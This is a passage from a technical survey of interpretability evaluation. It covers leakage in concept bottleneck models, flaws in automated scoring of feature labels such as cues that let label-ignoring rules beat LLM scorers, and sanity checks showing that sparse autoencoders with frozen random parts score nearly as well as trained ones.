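so a linear final layer with $V = WU(PU)^{\dagger}$ reproduces the original classifier exactly. If the concept layer also squashes its scores into a fixed range, the final layer must first undo the squashing, which takes more than a linear layer.

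Srivastava and colleagues had already proved a bound that doesn't require the activations to lie in a smaller subspace. With $d$ activations and $K$ random concepts, the average squared error in approximating a class score $w^\top a + b$ is at most

$$\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\frac{K}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{for } K<d$$

and zero once $K$ reaches $d$. Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the activations in the direction where they vary most. The newer result implies that far fewer than $d$ concepts may be enough. It also has a version for activations on a curved surface. There, the number of random concepts that preserves the distances between activations grows in proportion to $m$ but only with the logarithm of $d$, although the final layer may then have to be nonlinear.

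These proofs show that a suitable final layer exists, but training still has to find it. Training largely succeeded in Schmalwasser and colleagues' experiments on four image datasets, including the bird dataset. As they added random concepts, accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. Methods with meaningful concepts did only slightly better than classifiers with the same number of random ones.

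### Limiting the number of concepts

Undoing a random layer usually takes many weights. In the two-activation example the final layer needs both, and with hundreds of activations it may need hundreds for every class. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose comparing classifiers at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of nonzero weights per class:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{r=1}^{C}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[V_{rk}\neq 0]$$

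where $C$ is the number of classes. They tested several methods at an NEC of 5, along with a baseline whose $P$ consisted of random numbers. With CLIP as the backbone, the random baseline identified 25.4% of the birds correctly and their own method 60.4%. This is the kind of gap that the limit was meant to reveal.

But limiting each species to five concepts is not always strict enough. With a different backbone, ResNet-18, the random baseline scored 68.9%, fairly close to the 75.8% of the paper's own method and well above the 53.5% of Label-Free CBM, an earlier method that gets its concept labels from CLIP. The final layer could use any five of the 512 random concepts for each species, and some probably fitted that species by luck.

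Another way to limit concepts is to shorten the whole list. Yan and colleagues searched for a small set of useful attributes and reached 60.3% accuracy on the 200 bird species with only 32. Yang and colleagues' method needed 200 attributes to reach about the same accuracy. In Srivastava and colleagues' comparison, though, Yan and colleagues' method could use only five attributes in total, because its final layer connects every attribute to every class, and it scored 3.6%, far below the random baseline.

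Hiding the smaller contributions does not make a classifier sparse. Srivastava and colleagues took three methods trained without a sparsity limit, kept only the five largest weights for each bird species and set the rest to zero. This changed the predictions for 49% to 98% of photographs, depending on the method. Listing the "top five concepts" for each prediction would therefore leave out much of what determined it.

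De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, point out that NEC is too restrictive when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model. Yet a single class can need many, as with pineapples, which look quite different peeled and in a field. Their alternative, the number of contributing concepts (NCC), counts the concepts that matter to each prediction. The contribution of concept $k$ to class $r$ on image $i$ is the size of its score times its weight:

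$$u^{(i)}_{k,r} = \left|c^{(i)}_k V_{rk}\right|$$

NCC is the number of concepts, taken from the largest contribution downwards, that it takes to reach a share $\tau$ of the total. With $N$ images, and $u_{(s)}$ for the $s$-th largest contribution,

$$\text{NCC}_\tau = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{r=1}^{C}\min\Big\{\kappa : \sum_{s=1}^{\kappa}u^{(i)}_{(s),r} \ge \tau\sum_{k=1}^{K}u^{(i)}_{k,r}\Big\}$$

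De Santis and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.95. If four concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4 to the score for "cardinal", the three largest make up 96% of the total, so the count for this case is 3. NEC would be 4. At $\tau=1$ the two measures are equal, as long as no concept score is zero.

### Annotations that give away the class

De Santis and colleagues used this measure to test Srivastava and colleagues' method on the bird photographs. They replaced every concept name with the word "bird" and a random dictionary word, such as "bird pizza", and left the rest of the method unchanged. The classifier came close to the 76.7% accuracy of the original network without a bottleneck, at an NCC of only about 1.5. Since a typical prediction used only one or two concepts, the final layer could hardly have been reconstructing the activations, so the information must have been entering somewhere else.

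The accuracy with random names came from the annotations. Suppose "bird pizza" is on the list of concepts for cardinals. The detector searches for a bird pizza only in photographs of cardinals, and by mistake it finds one in, say, 20 out of 30. Every photograph of another species counts as a "no" because the detector never searched it. A concept layer trained on these annotations learns to recognize cardinals. The same would happen with "red crest", so high accuracy does not show that the "red crest" score depends on crests.

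Srivastava and colleagues' comparison with a layer of random numbers cannot show whether information leaked in through the annotations, because that layer uses no annotations. Their method beat this baseline by 7 points at an NEC of 5, and they took the baseline's lower accuracy as a sign that the limit was controlling leakage. Testing with random names can expose leakage through the annotations, and random names did about as well as real ones.

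When De Santis and colleagues had the detector search every photograph for every concept, accuracy dropped substantially for both real and random names. Accuracy again depended on sparsity and was higher with more concepts. Real names gave slightly higher accuracy than random ones when NCC was low.

De Santis and colleagues' own method did better. It trains an SAE on the backbone's activations and has GPT-4.1 name each feature from photographs that activate it and others that do not. GPT-4.1 then annotates up to about 1,000 photographs per concept, spread across the species so that no concept is tied to a single species. At an NCC of 3 to 5, the method with real names scored higher than both its random-name version and the detector that searched every photograph. At 5, it scored 73.7%, against 69.1% for the detector. From about 10 upwards, real names were no better than random ones. De Santis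 and colleagues acknowledge that random words still score much higher than chance, so limiting NCC reduces leakage without eliminating it.

Some of the advantage of real names may come from the photographs that accompanied them. When GPT-4.1 annotated a real concept, it also received 25 photographs that strongly activated the feature. De Santis and colleagues reasonably left these out for the random names, because the photographs would have revealed the original concept.

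The annotations themselves were far from perfect. De Santis and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's answers with human labels for 293 bird attributes. When the model judged 25 photographs at once, its answers matched the labels 65.9% of the time if it was given only the concept's name and 69.5% if it was also given example photographs. Judging one photograph at a time raised agreement to 74.0%, but would have raised the cost of annotating ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, from $370 to $9,250. Some of the disagreements are probably not the model's mistakes, because the human labels come from single non-expert annotators and are unreliable too. Newer models may annotate more accurately and cheaply.

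### A fixed rule in place of the trained layer

If a trained final layer can compensate for meaningless concepts, one solution is to remove it. Schmalwasser and colleagues did this with a synthetic dataset called Elements, in which each picture for the classification task shows one object with a shape, a color and a texture, such as a red striped square. Because they knew the true concepts, they could replace the final layer with a fixed rule that assigns the right class whenever the concept scores are right. The rule uses the "striped" score as a measure of stripes, which is how a reader would interpret it. With 36 classes, guessing would score about 0.03.

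Some versions of the concept layer learned their concepts from correctly labeled pictures that differed from those in the task. Others learned from the task's own pictures, with imperfect labels.

| How the concept layer was trained | Share of concepts correct | Accuracy with trained final layer | Accuracy with fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own pictures, correct labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
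| Several objects per picture, all sharing the concept | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several objects per picture, at least one with the concept | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Visually different pictures, such as abstract patterns | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| The task's own pictures, 25% random noise in the labels | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Labels from DINOv3, another vision model | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
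| Labels from Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

All eight versions look equally good if judged only by their trained final layers. But the fixed rule shows that the concept scores, taken at face value, work almost perfectly in three versions and are close to useless in two.

Random errors in the labels did little harm. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, a striped object is still labeled "striped" three times out of four, and a plain one only one time in four, so a model can still learn the difference. Errors are more damaging when they follow a pattern in the pictures. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a vision model that reports a boat whenever it detects water. A concept layer trained on those labels would learn to use "boat" as a label for water.

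Grounding DINO often failed to find the concepts in Elements at all, though it labeled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute the failures to its training on natural images, whereas Elements consists of geometric shapes on a white background. The score of 0.04 shows how badly a concept layer can fail without affecting the final accuracy, but it does not show that the same method fails this badly on birds.

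### Testing the concepts directly

The fixed rule requires true concept labels and a known relation between concepts and classes. Bird species do not follow such an exact rule, since males, females and young birds of one species can look different. Where annotators have recorded the attributes, independent training approximates the fixed rule, because $f$ learns from the recorded attributes rather than from the scores that $g$ produces. Most of the newer methods were developed because such attribute records do not exist.

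With a small labeled sample, researchers can at least check how often each concept score is correct, but an average over concepts can mislead. The Grounding DINO version got 85% of individual concepts right and still failed the fixed-rule test. If each picture has three of twelve possible attributes, a layer that marks every attribute absent would be 75% accurate but would give the rule no information for telling pictures apart. It makes more sense to report separately how often the layer detects concepts that are present and how often it reports ones that are absent.

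Another option is to compare directions in activation space. Schmalwasser and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each learned concept direction and one learned from correct labels, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The version with random label noise had a similarity of only 0.02 even though its concepts were 98% accurate, so a low similarity is weak evidence that a concept is wrong.

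For concepts learned from a separate collection of pictures, they propose a test that needs no concept labels for the task. It trains a classifier to tell the two collections apart from the backbone's activations. If this classifier's error rate is $\epsilon$, the estimated difference between the collections is

$$\hat d \approx 2(1-2\epsilon)$$

The estimate is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. Its correlation with how much worse the concept layer did on new pictures was above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 on the birds, where the concepts came from a general image collection. The test assumes that each concept means the same thing in both collections, so it can detect unfamiliar pictures but not a wrong name.

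One way to compare labels from different vision models is to measure how strongly the labeling errors correlate with the backbone's activations. This requires some true labels, and the resulting ranking can be misleading. Grounding DINO ranked best on Elements because it had the lowest average correlation (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), but with the fixed rule it had the worst score of the three by a wide margin. The correlation doesn't measure how large the errors are, so researchers should also check the error rate.

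Leakage can occur even when a classifier gets every concept right. The version trained on the task's own pictures did so, but a separate measure showed that its trained final layer was still using extra information in the scores. To be sure that predictions depend only on the named concepts, its builders would have to keep the fixed rule in the finished classifier and accept lower accuracy when the concept scores are wrong.

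## Do scores for feature labels depend on what the labels say?

Outside concept bottleneck models, a person or a language model usually writes the label after training, based on what the feature responds to. The usual scores for these labels use the label in the calculation, so a wrong label should lower the score. How much it lowers the score depends on the formula and the test examples. On one large set of stored results, a rule that ignored the labels scored higher than the language models that read them.

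### How a label gets its score

In Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues measured each feature's overlap with every concept on a list of about 1,200. For feature $k$ and concept $c$, they added up the pixels over all images $x$ before dividing:

$$\text{overlap}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

where $M_k(x)$ is the region in which the feature is strongly active and $L_c(x)$ is the region that shows the concept. If the feature's regions cover 100 pixels, the lamps cover 80, and 60 pixels belong to both, the overlap is 60/120, or 0.5. The concept with the highest overlap becomes the label. A feature that responds to something missing from the list will therefore score badly, however clear its meaning.

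Labels for text features are usually free-form descriptions, so there is no fixed list to check them against. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes the earlier standard scoring method, simulation, which Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023. A language model receives a label and some text, and predicts how active the feature is on each token (a word or piece of a word). The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

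Simulation is expensive because it needs a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed several cheaper tests, including these two:

- In detection, the scorer reads a label and several short texts, and says which texts activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, some tokens in each text have marks around them, and the scorer says whether the marked tokens fit the label. In texts that activate the feature, the marks show where it was active.

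A label can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection if it names the right tokens but misses the context in which the feature activates on them. In both tests the scorer stands in for a human reader, but the scores don't measure whether it reads labels as people do.

Yes-or-no answers like these can be scored by balanced accuracy:

$$\text{BA}=\tfrac12\left(\text{share of active examples answered yes}+\text{share of inactive examples answered no}\right)$$

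With 20 active examples and 5 inactive ones, a scorer that always answers yes is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Suppose a feature is active on 10 of 1,000 short texts, and those 10 are the only ones that mention Monday. This example compares the correct label with three worse ones.

| Label | Texts that fit the label | Of these, texts that activate the feature | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Overlap | Correlation |
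|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| any day of the week | 20 | 10 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Monday morning | 5 | 5 | 0.995 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Paris | 10 | 0 | 0.980 | 0.495 | 0 | −0.01 |

Accuracy is nearly useless here. The label "Paris" is unrelated to the feature but still scores 0.98, because most texts neither mention Paris nor activate the feature. Balanced accuracy gives low scores to "Paris" and "Monday morning" but hardly penalizes the label that is too broad.

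Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two kinds of error into sanity checks. Both checks start with the list of inputs that contain a feature's correct concept. The Missing Labels Test drops each input from the list with a probability of one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds random inputs until the list is about twice as long, which imitates a label that is too broad. ("Labels" in these names means entries in the list, not the words attached to features.)

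Either change should lower the score. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted how often it fell by more than 0.001. They used real features from eight vision and language settings, as well as simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. To pass, a metric had to fall for more than 90% of features in every test. Five of the 18 metrics passed. The table shows the results on real features for those five and some of the metrics that failed.

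| Metric | Score fell with entries missing | Score fell with extra entries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Overlap | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fail |
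| Correlation, with half the examples chosen for high activation | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |

Most of the failures come from rare features. If a feature is active on a share $p$ of inputs, doubling its list lowers balanced accuracy by about $p/2$. The drop is 0.005 in the Monday example, but only 0.00005 for a feature active on one input in 10,000, as SAE features often are.

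Oikarinen and colleagues treat these checks as necessary but not sufficient. They also tested the metrics on neurons with known functions, such as the output neuron for a particular class, and measured how reliably the correct labels outranked incorrect ones. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1, but its score was only 0.66 when half the examples were chosen for high activation. Cosine similarity came second, but it changes if a constant is added to all of a feature's activations, so it may be riskier than its results suggest.

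The checks also affect how to interpret some evaluations with human raters. Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 image patches that strongly activated a feature and asked whether a label described most of them. Among features that people could describe consistently, raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. But Oikarinen and colleagues point out that a test that shows only strongly activating inputs essentially measures recall. A rater could accept "animal" for a feature that responds only to pets, because the rater never sees an animal that leaves the feature inactive.

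### High scores that did not survive stricter tests

Simulation tests usually mix texts that strongly activate a feature with random ones, since random texts alone would contain few activations. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) showed what this mix can miss. They used OpenAI's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL, which GPT-4 had written and scored. Roughly 1,700 labels, the top 0.6%, had simulation scores of at least 0.8, and the researchers sampled 300 of these.

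For each label, a language model listed words or phrases that fit it, and the researchers checked whether these activated the neuron. They also searched a large collection of text for strings that activated the neuron, and checked whether these fit the label. On average, precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. Random pairings of labels and neurons had an F1 of zero, so the labels carried information. But a neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and not on "Thursday", and it also responded to part of a sentence about Philadelphia.

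Huang and colleagues explain how such a label can get a high simulation score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation test uses five texts that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones. The mistake can only show up if "2001" appears in a random text. If a share $q$ of all texts contain it, the chance of this is

$$1-(1-q)^5\approx 5q$$

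With $q$ at 0.1%, the test would miss the mistake about 99.5% of the time. A better test deliberately includes texts that fit the label, whether or not they activate the neuron.

Their second test was causal. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, replacing its value with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues tried such replacements on groups of neurons whose labels shared a concept. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing them by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words worked much better. Replacing a single neuron's value never changed the model's behavior in any of the tasks.

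These labels may still be right about when the neurons are active, even if later layers make little use of those neurons. Conversely, Paulo and colleagues found an SAE feature that makes a model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs, and its detection score was only 0.6.

Vague wording in the labels also caused problems. More than 30% of the labels in OpenAI's collection contained the phrase "related to", and it is hard to tell exactly which words a label like "pizza and related food items" covers. GPT-2 XL and the 2023 version of GPT-4 are now old, so these error rates may not apply to current labels, although the sampling problem does not depend on the model.

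### Scoring well without the label

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for simple rules that do well on these tests while ignoring the label. The main data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features, labels and scoring results. The data covered 500 random features from an SAE for GPT-2 small and 1,001 fuzzing runs, nearly all by two language models. A typical run has 20 active examples and 5 inactive ones.

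The software that builds the examples marks tokens in a way that reveals which examples are active. It cuts each active example around the feature's strongest activation. The examples are 17 tokens long, so the peak usually falls on the ninth token (91.3% of cases). The software then marks every token with at least 30% of the maximum activation, which nearly always includes the ninth. In inactive examples, it chooses which tokens to mark with a random-number generator, but it resets the generator to the same starting point each time. The marks therefore fall repeatedly in the same places, and almost never on the ninth token.

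The rule "answer yes if the ninth token is marked" had a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models, which were given the labels, averaged 0.838 (0.864 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.812 for Llama 3.1 70B). Inactive examples had 3.6 marks on average and active ones had 1.9, and a rule that used only the number of marks scored 0.969.

These figures depend on marks that Chen reconstructed from the software's code, because Neuronpedia stores the text, the activations and the scorer's answers but not the marks. Chen also had to infer which version of the software had run. A wrong guess about the random starting point would affect only where the marks fall in inactive examples, because the stored activations determine the marks in active ones.

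Chen therefore repeated the calculation with those positions chosen at random. With 3.6 marks spread over 17 tokens, one would land on the ninth token about a fifth of the time, and the rule would then wrongly answer yes. Its balanced accuracy falls to 0.880, which is still above 0.838, but the rule beats the language model on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could be chance (p = 0.16). The rule that counts marks does not use their positions, so its score of 0.969 is more reliable.

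Other versions of the test have different cues. Newer Neuronpedia runs for another model, Gemma 2 2B, use 127-token examples in which the peak can be anywhere. The rule about the central token scored only 0.552 on these runs. But inactive examples still had about twice as many marks as active ones, and counting marks scored 0.981, while the language models scored 0.794. This comparison covers only 27 runs on 12 features. In Delphi, software developed from Paulo and colleagues' work, inactive examples always have a mark at the same position. Answering yes when that position was unmarked scored 0.978.

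There is a limit to what any rule based only on the marks can achieve:

$$\text{BA}\le\tfrac12\left(1+\text{TV}\right)$$

Here TV is the total variation distance between the marks on active and inactive examples. It is 0 if the two kinds of example have the same distribution of marks, and 1 if the marks always distinguish them. One remedy is to give each inactive example the marks from a random active example of the same feature and length. Every rule based on the marks alone would then score 0.5 on average. Chen derived this remedy but did not build a test with it.

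Simulation has a different cue. OpenAI's test sets mix passages that strongly activate a neuron with random ones, so a scorer can do fairly well by telling the passages apart, even if it cannot find the right tokens within them. The correlation $r$ splits into two parts:

$$r=\sqrt{(1-v)(1-\hat v)}\;r_{\text{within}}+\sqrt{v\,\hat v}\;r_{\text{between}}$$

The first part comes from differences between tokens in the same passage, and the second from differences between the passages' averages. Here $v$ is the share of the variance in the real activations that lies between passages, and $\hat v$ is the same share for the predictions.

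On 400 of OpenAI's neurons, predicting each passage's true average activation for every token in it would score 0.288, while GPT-4's published simulations scored 0.160. OpenAI's files list the five most strongly activating passages first, and predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 elsewhere scored 0.227. Chen came up with this rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 was not given the order of the passages. The rule's score therefore shows how well activations can be predicted from the order of passages in the files, but not that GPT-4 used this information.

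### Do language models use the cues?

A simple rule can beat a language model even if the model ignores the cue and compares the tokens with the label. Testing whether language models follow the cue requires examples in which the cue points to the wrong answer. For the rule about the ninth token, Chen found only 16 of these for each of three scorers. Eleven were active examples without a central mark, and the scorers correctly accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them. The other five were inactive examples with a central mark, and all three scorers correctly rejected them all.

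So the language models rarely followed this cue where it could be checked, though 16 examples are very few. It is less clear whether the number of marks influenced them. Their answers tended to be more accurate on features where the counting rule did well, with a rank correlation of about 0.3, but this may be because some features are easier.

A scorer trained on such data can learn the cues. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's examples to predict where features are active. On new features, its predictions had a correlation of 0.526 with the real activations. The same model trained without labels reached 0.438, or 83% of the original correlation.

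To remove the cue about position, Chen cut 64-token passages from ordinary web text for 49 features. Half the passages contained an activation at a random position, and the rest were random text. Always predicting activity at the same position now scored at most 0.015. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text, scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so its score depended heavily on the labels' content. About 0.285 of the 0.331 came from telling tokens apart within passages.

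Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, scored 0.194 with real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so the labels mattered here too. But 0.194 was not clearly better than the 0.171 that someone could score by knowing the best position for each feature in advance.

Jev's scores averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's examples and 0.331 on the natural passages, and were higher on the examples for 44 of the 49 features. The examples and passages also differed in length and in their mix of active and inactive text, so the position cue may not explain the whole gap. The features ranked similarly on both sets, though, with a rank correlation of 0.732. Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's examples correlated less strongly with the position cue (0.512). Chen concluded, using a criterion set in advance, that the cue had not been shown to reorder the features.

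This is weak reassurance because the test used one scorer and 49 features from one SAE. The test could also have missed a smaller effect on the ranking. When Chen tried it on artificial rankings that mixed the cue with the natural scores, it did not detect a problem until the cue had a weight of about 0.6.

### Scores that change when the label does not

Even a score that depends on the label may depend more on other things. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the text dataset, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the labels, and the wording of the labels. They then compared the effects of these choices with the effect of changing the SAE architecture. Researchers often use the scores to compare architectures.

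The choices in the pipeline affected scores far more than the architecture did. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 50% of the measured variance, the collection of text for 38%, and the architecture for 2%. The architecture's largest share for any score was 15%, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the collection of text accounted for 46%. These percentages are approximate because the experiments did not cover every combination of choices.

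Some of the variation between text collections may be legitimate, since a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. That reason doesn't apply to variation between random draws. In one case, five draws led to nearly identical labels for the same feature, yet the simulation scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729, while the detection score was 0.650 every time. The ten best features in one draw generally overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, or less.

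Rewording a label without changing its meaning should hardly affect its score. Van der Ben and colleagues tested this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that reflects stable differences between features. Across paraphrases, the correlation on the two models was 0.86 and 0.93 for simulation, 0.82 and 0.93 for detection, and only 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing.

They take this to mean that fuzzing scores depend on the surface wording of labels. Another possible explanation is that the scores were so close to chance that even small random errors hid the differences between features. On Pythia-160M, the average fuzzing scores were mostly between 0.53 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance.

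The large swings in simulation scores may not occur in every version of that test either. The study prompts for one number per text, whereas the original method predicts a number for every token. The study also used only one scorer and one layer of each model. Still, it makes a recommendation that is easy to follow, which is to repeat the evaluation with several random draws and report how stable the scores are before comparing architectures.

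### What to report beside a score

Chen proposes reporting each score next to the best result from a set of rules that ignore the label, on the same examples:

$$\left(\text{score}(f),\ \max_{g\in\mathcal G}\text{score}(g)\right)$$

Here $f$ is the scorer and $\mathcal G$ is the set of rules, which researchers should choose before seeing the results. A score counts as evidence about the label only if it beats every rule in the set and shuffling the labels lowers it to the best rule's score or below. The table applies this test to the main results.

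| Test and scorer | Real labels | Shuffled labels | Best rule that ignores labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, GPT-2 small, language models (balanced accuracy) | 0.838 | not reported | 0.979 |
| Fuzzing, Gemma 2 2B, language models (balanced accuracy) | 0.794 | not reported | 0.981 |
| Simulation, OpenAI's neurons, GPT-4 (correlation) | 0.160 | not reported | 0.227 |
| Simulation, OpenAI's neurons, Jev (correlation) | 0.197 | 0.017 | 0.227 |
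| Simulation, natural passages, Jev (correlation) | 0.331 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| Simulation, natural passages, Llama 3.1 8B (correlation) | 0.194 | 0.019 | 0.015 |

Jev's result on OpenAI's neurons shows why both comparisons are useful. Shuffling the labels cut its score from 0.197 to 0.017, so the score clearly depended on what the labels said. But a rule that ignores the labels and predicts activity in the first five passages scored 0.227, so a score of about 0.2 on this test doesn't show that a label is good.

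Both comparisons leave the feature and the network unchanged, so they do not show whether the score would be just as high for a network with random weights.

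## Do agreement scores fall when the features, the network or the targets are random?

Some agreement scores fall a lot, but several popular ones barely change. Researchers have frozen parts of SAEs at random values, trained SAEs on untrained networks, and trained probes to predict random answers. In several of these tests, the random version scored almost as well as the real one.

### SAEs with random parts

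An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation vector $a$ and computes how active each feature is:

$$z = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}a + b)$$

where $\sigma$ sets most of the values to zero. The decoder holds the directions $d_j$ that these values multiply. The encoder therefore determines when a feature is active, and the decoder determines what the feature contributes to the reconstruction. Ordinary training adjusts both.

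Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three kinds of SAE with one part held at or near random values:

- In the Frozen Decoder, the directions stay random throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or more (an angle of about 37 degrees). The encoder learns freely.
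- In the Frozen Encoder, the weights that decide which contexts activate each feature stay random. The activation thresholds and the decoder still learn.

None of these is random throughout, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder learns in both parts.

The main experiments used activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model. Each SAE had 73,728 features and trained on 500 million tokens. Korznikov and colleagues then compared the SAEs on four measures. The first is explained variance:

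$$\text{EV} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert a-\mathbb{E}[a]\rVert^2}$$

where $\hat a$ is the reconstruction. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always predicting the average. The second is an automated interpretability score, the accuracy with which GPT-4o-mini uses a label to pick out the texts that activate a feature. For the third, sparse probing, researchers choose the feature that best tracks a concept, such as a person's profession, and train a probe on that feature alone. Guessing would score 0.5 on either of these tests.

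The fourth measure is causal editing. A researcher transfers some feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and the model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language. The score averages how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts unchanged.

The best frozen SAE scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. The scores were 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But the best frozen SAE was not the same one each time, as the results for one architecture (BatchTopK) show:

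| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No frozen version does about as well as full training on every measure. The Soft-Frozen Decoder matches full training on causal editing but scores about 13 points lower on probing with five features. The Frozen Decoder does well on probing but poorly on editing.

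The one-feature probing result still undermines that test. Full training scores 22 points above guessing and the Frozen Decoder scores 19, so random directions are enough for most of the score. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will track almost any concept by chance. The Frozen Encoder, which scores 14 points above guessing, tests this better because chance alone decides which contexts its features favor.

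In causal editing, an edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it fails completely at the first half of the task and succeeds completely at the second. The Frozen Decoder's 0.554 is close to that. In another experiment, on the language model Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE learned nothing, with an explained variance of 0 and probing accuracy at chance. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, and the fully trained SAE of the same architecture scored only 0.527. The near-tie on that layer mostly shows that neither SAE's edits worked.

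A label describes when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder. Two of the three frozen versions have a trained encoder, so their high interpretability scores do not show that random features are easy to label. The Frozen Encoder version, whose encoder is not trained, tests this more directly, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues introduced the Soft-Frozen Decoder because ordinary training seems to move the decoder directions very little at first. After 5% of training, one SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, out of a final 0.86, while most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. The Soft-Frozen Decoder keeps each direction within 37 degrees of its starting point. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the chance that a randomly chosen target direction lies within 37 degrees of any of the 73,728 starting points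 is below $10^{-315}$. The decoder therefore could not have turned to point at the network's own features unless they happened to lie near its starting points. The encoder may still have learned something useful, because it can respond to a meaningful context even if the matching decoder direction is arbitrary.

### Data with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them. The SAEs had the right number of features and the right target for how many should be active. For each true direction $f_i$, the researchers then looked for the closest direction in the SAE:

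$$\text{recovery}(f_i)=\max_j \frac{\langle f_i, d_j\rangle}{\lVert f_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}$$

In the more realistic version of the test, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAE architectures had an explained variance of about 0.71, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. Missing a feature that appears once in 100,000 data points hardly affects the reconstruction, so optimizing explained variance does little to make an SAE learn it.

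TopK was the exception, recovering 43% of the features. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 despite an explained variance of about 0.67. TopK keeps a fixed number of features active for every input, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think the stricter rule allows fewer alternative solutions that reconstruct the data equally well. TopK did not keep this advantage on Gemma, where its frozen versions again scored close to the fully trained one.

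They repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset from 2026 in which features are correlated with each other. With 20 active features, the results were:

| Architecture | Explained variance | Average recovery (cosine similarity) |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

The architectures rank in the same order in both columns. Explained variance may therefore help in choosing between SAEs trained on the same data, even though a high value does not show that an SAE has found the true features.

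### Saliency maps of untrained networks

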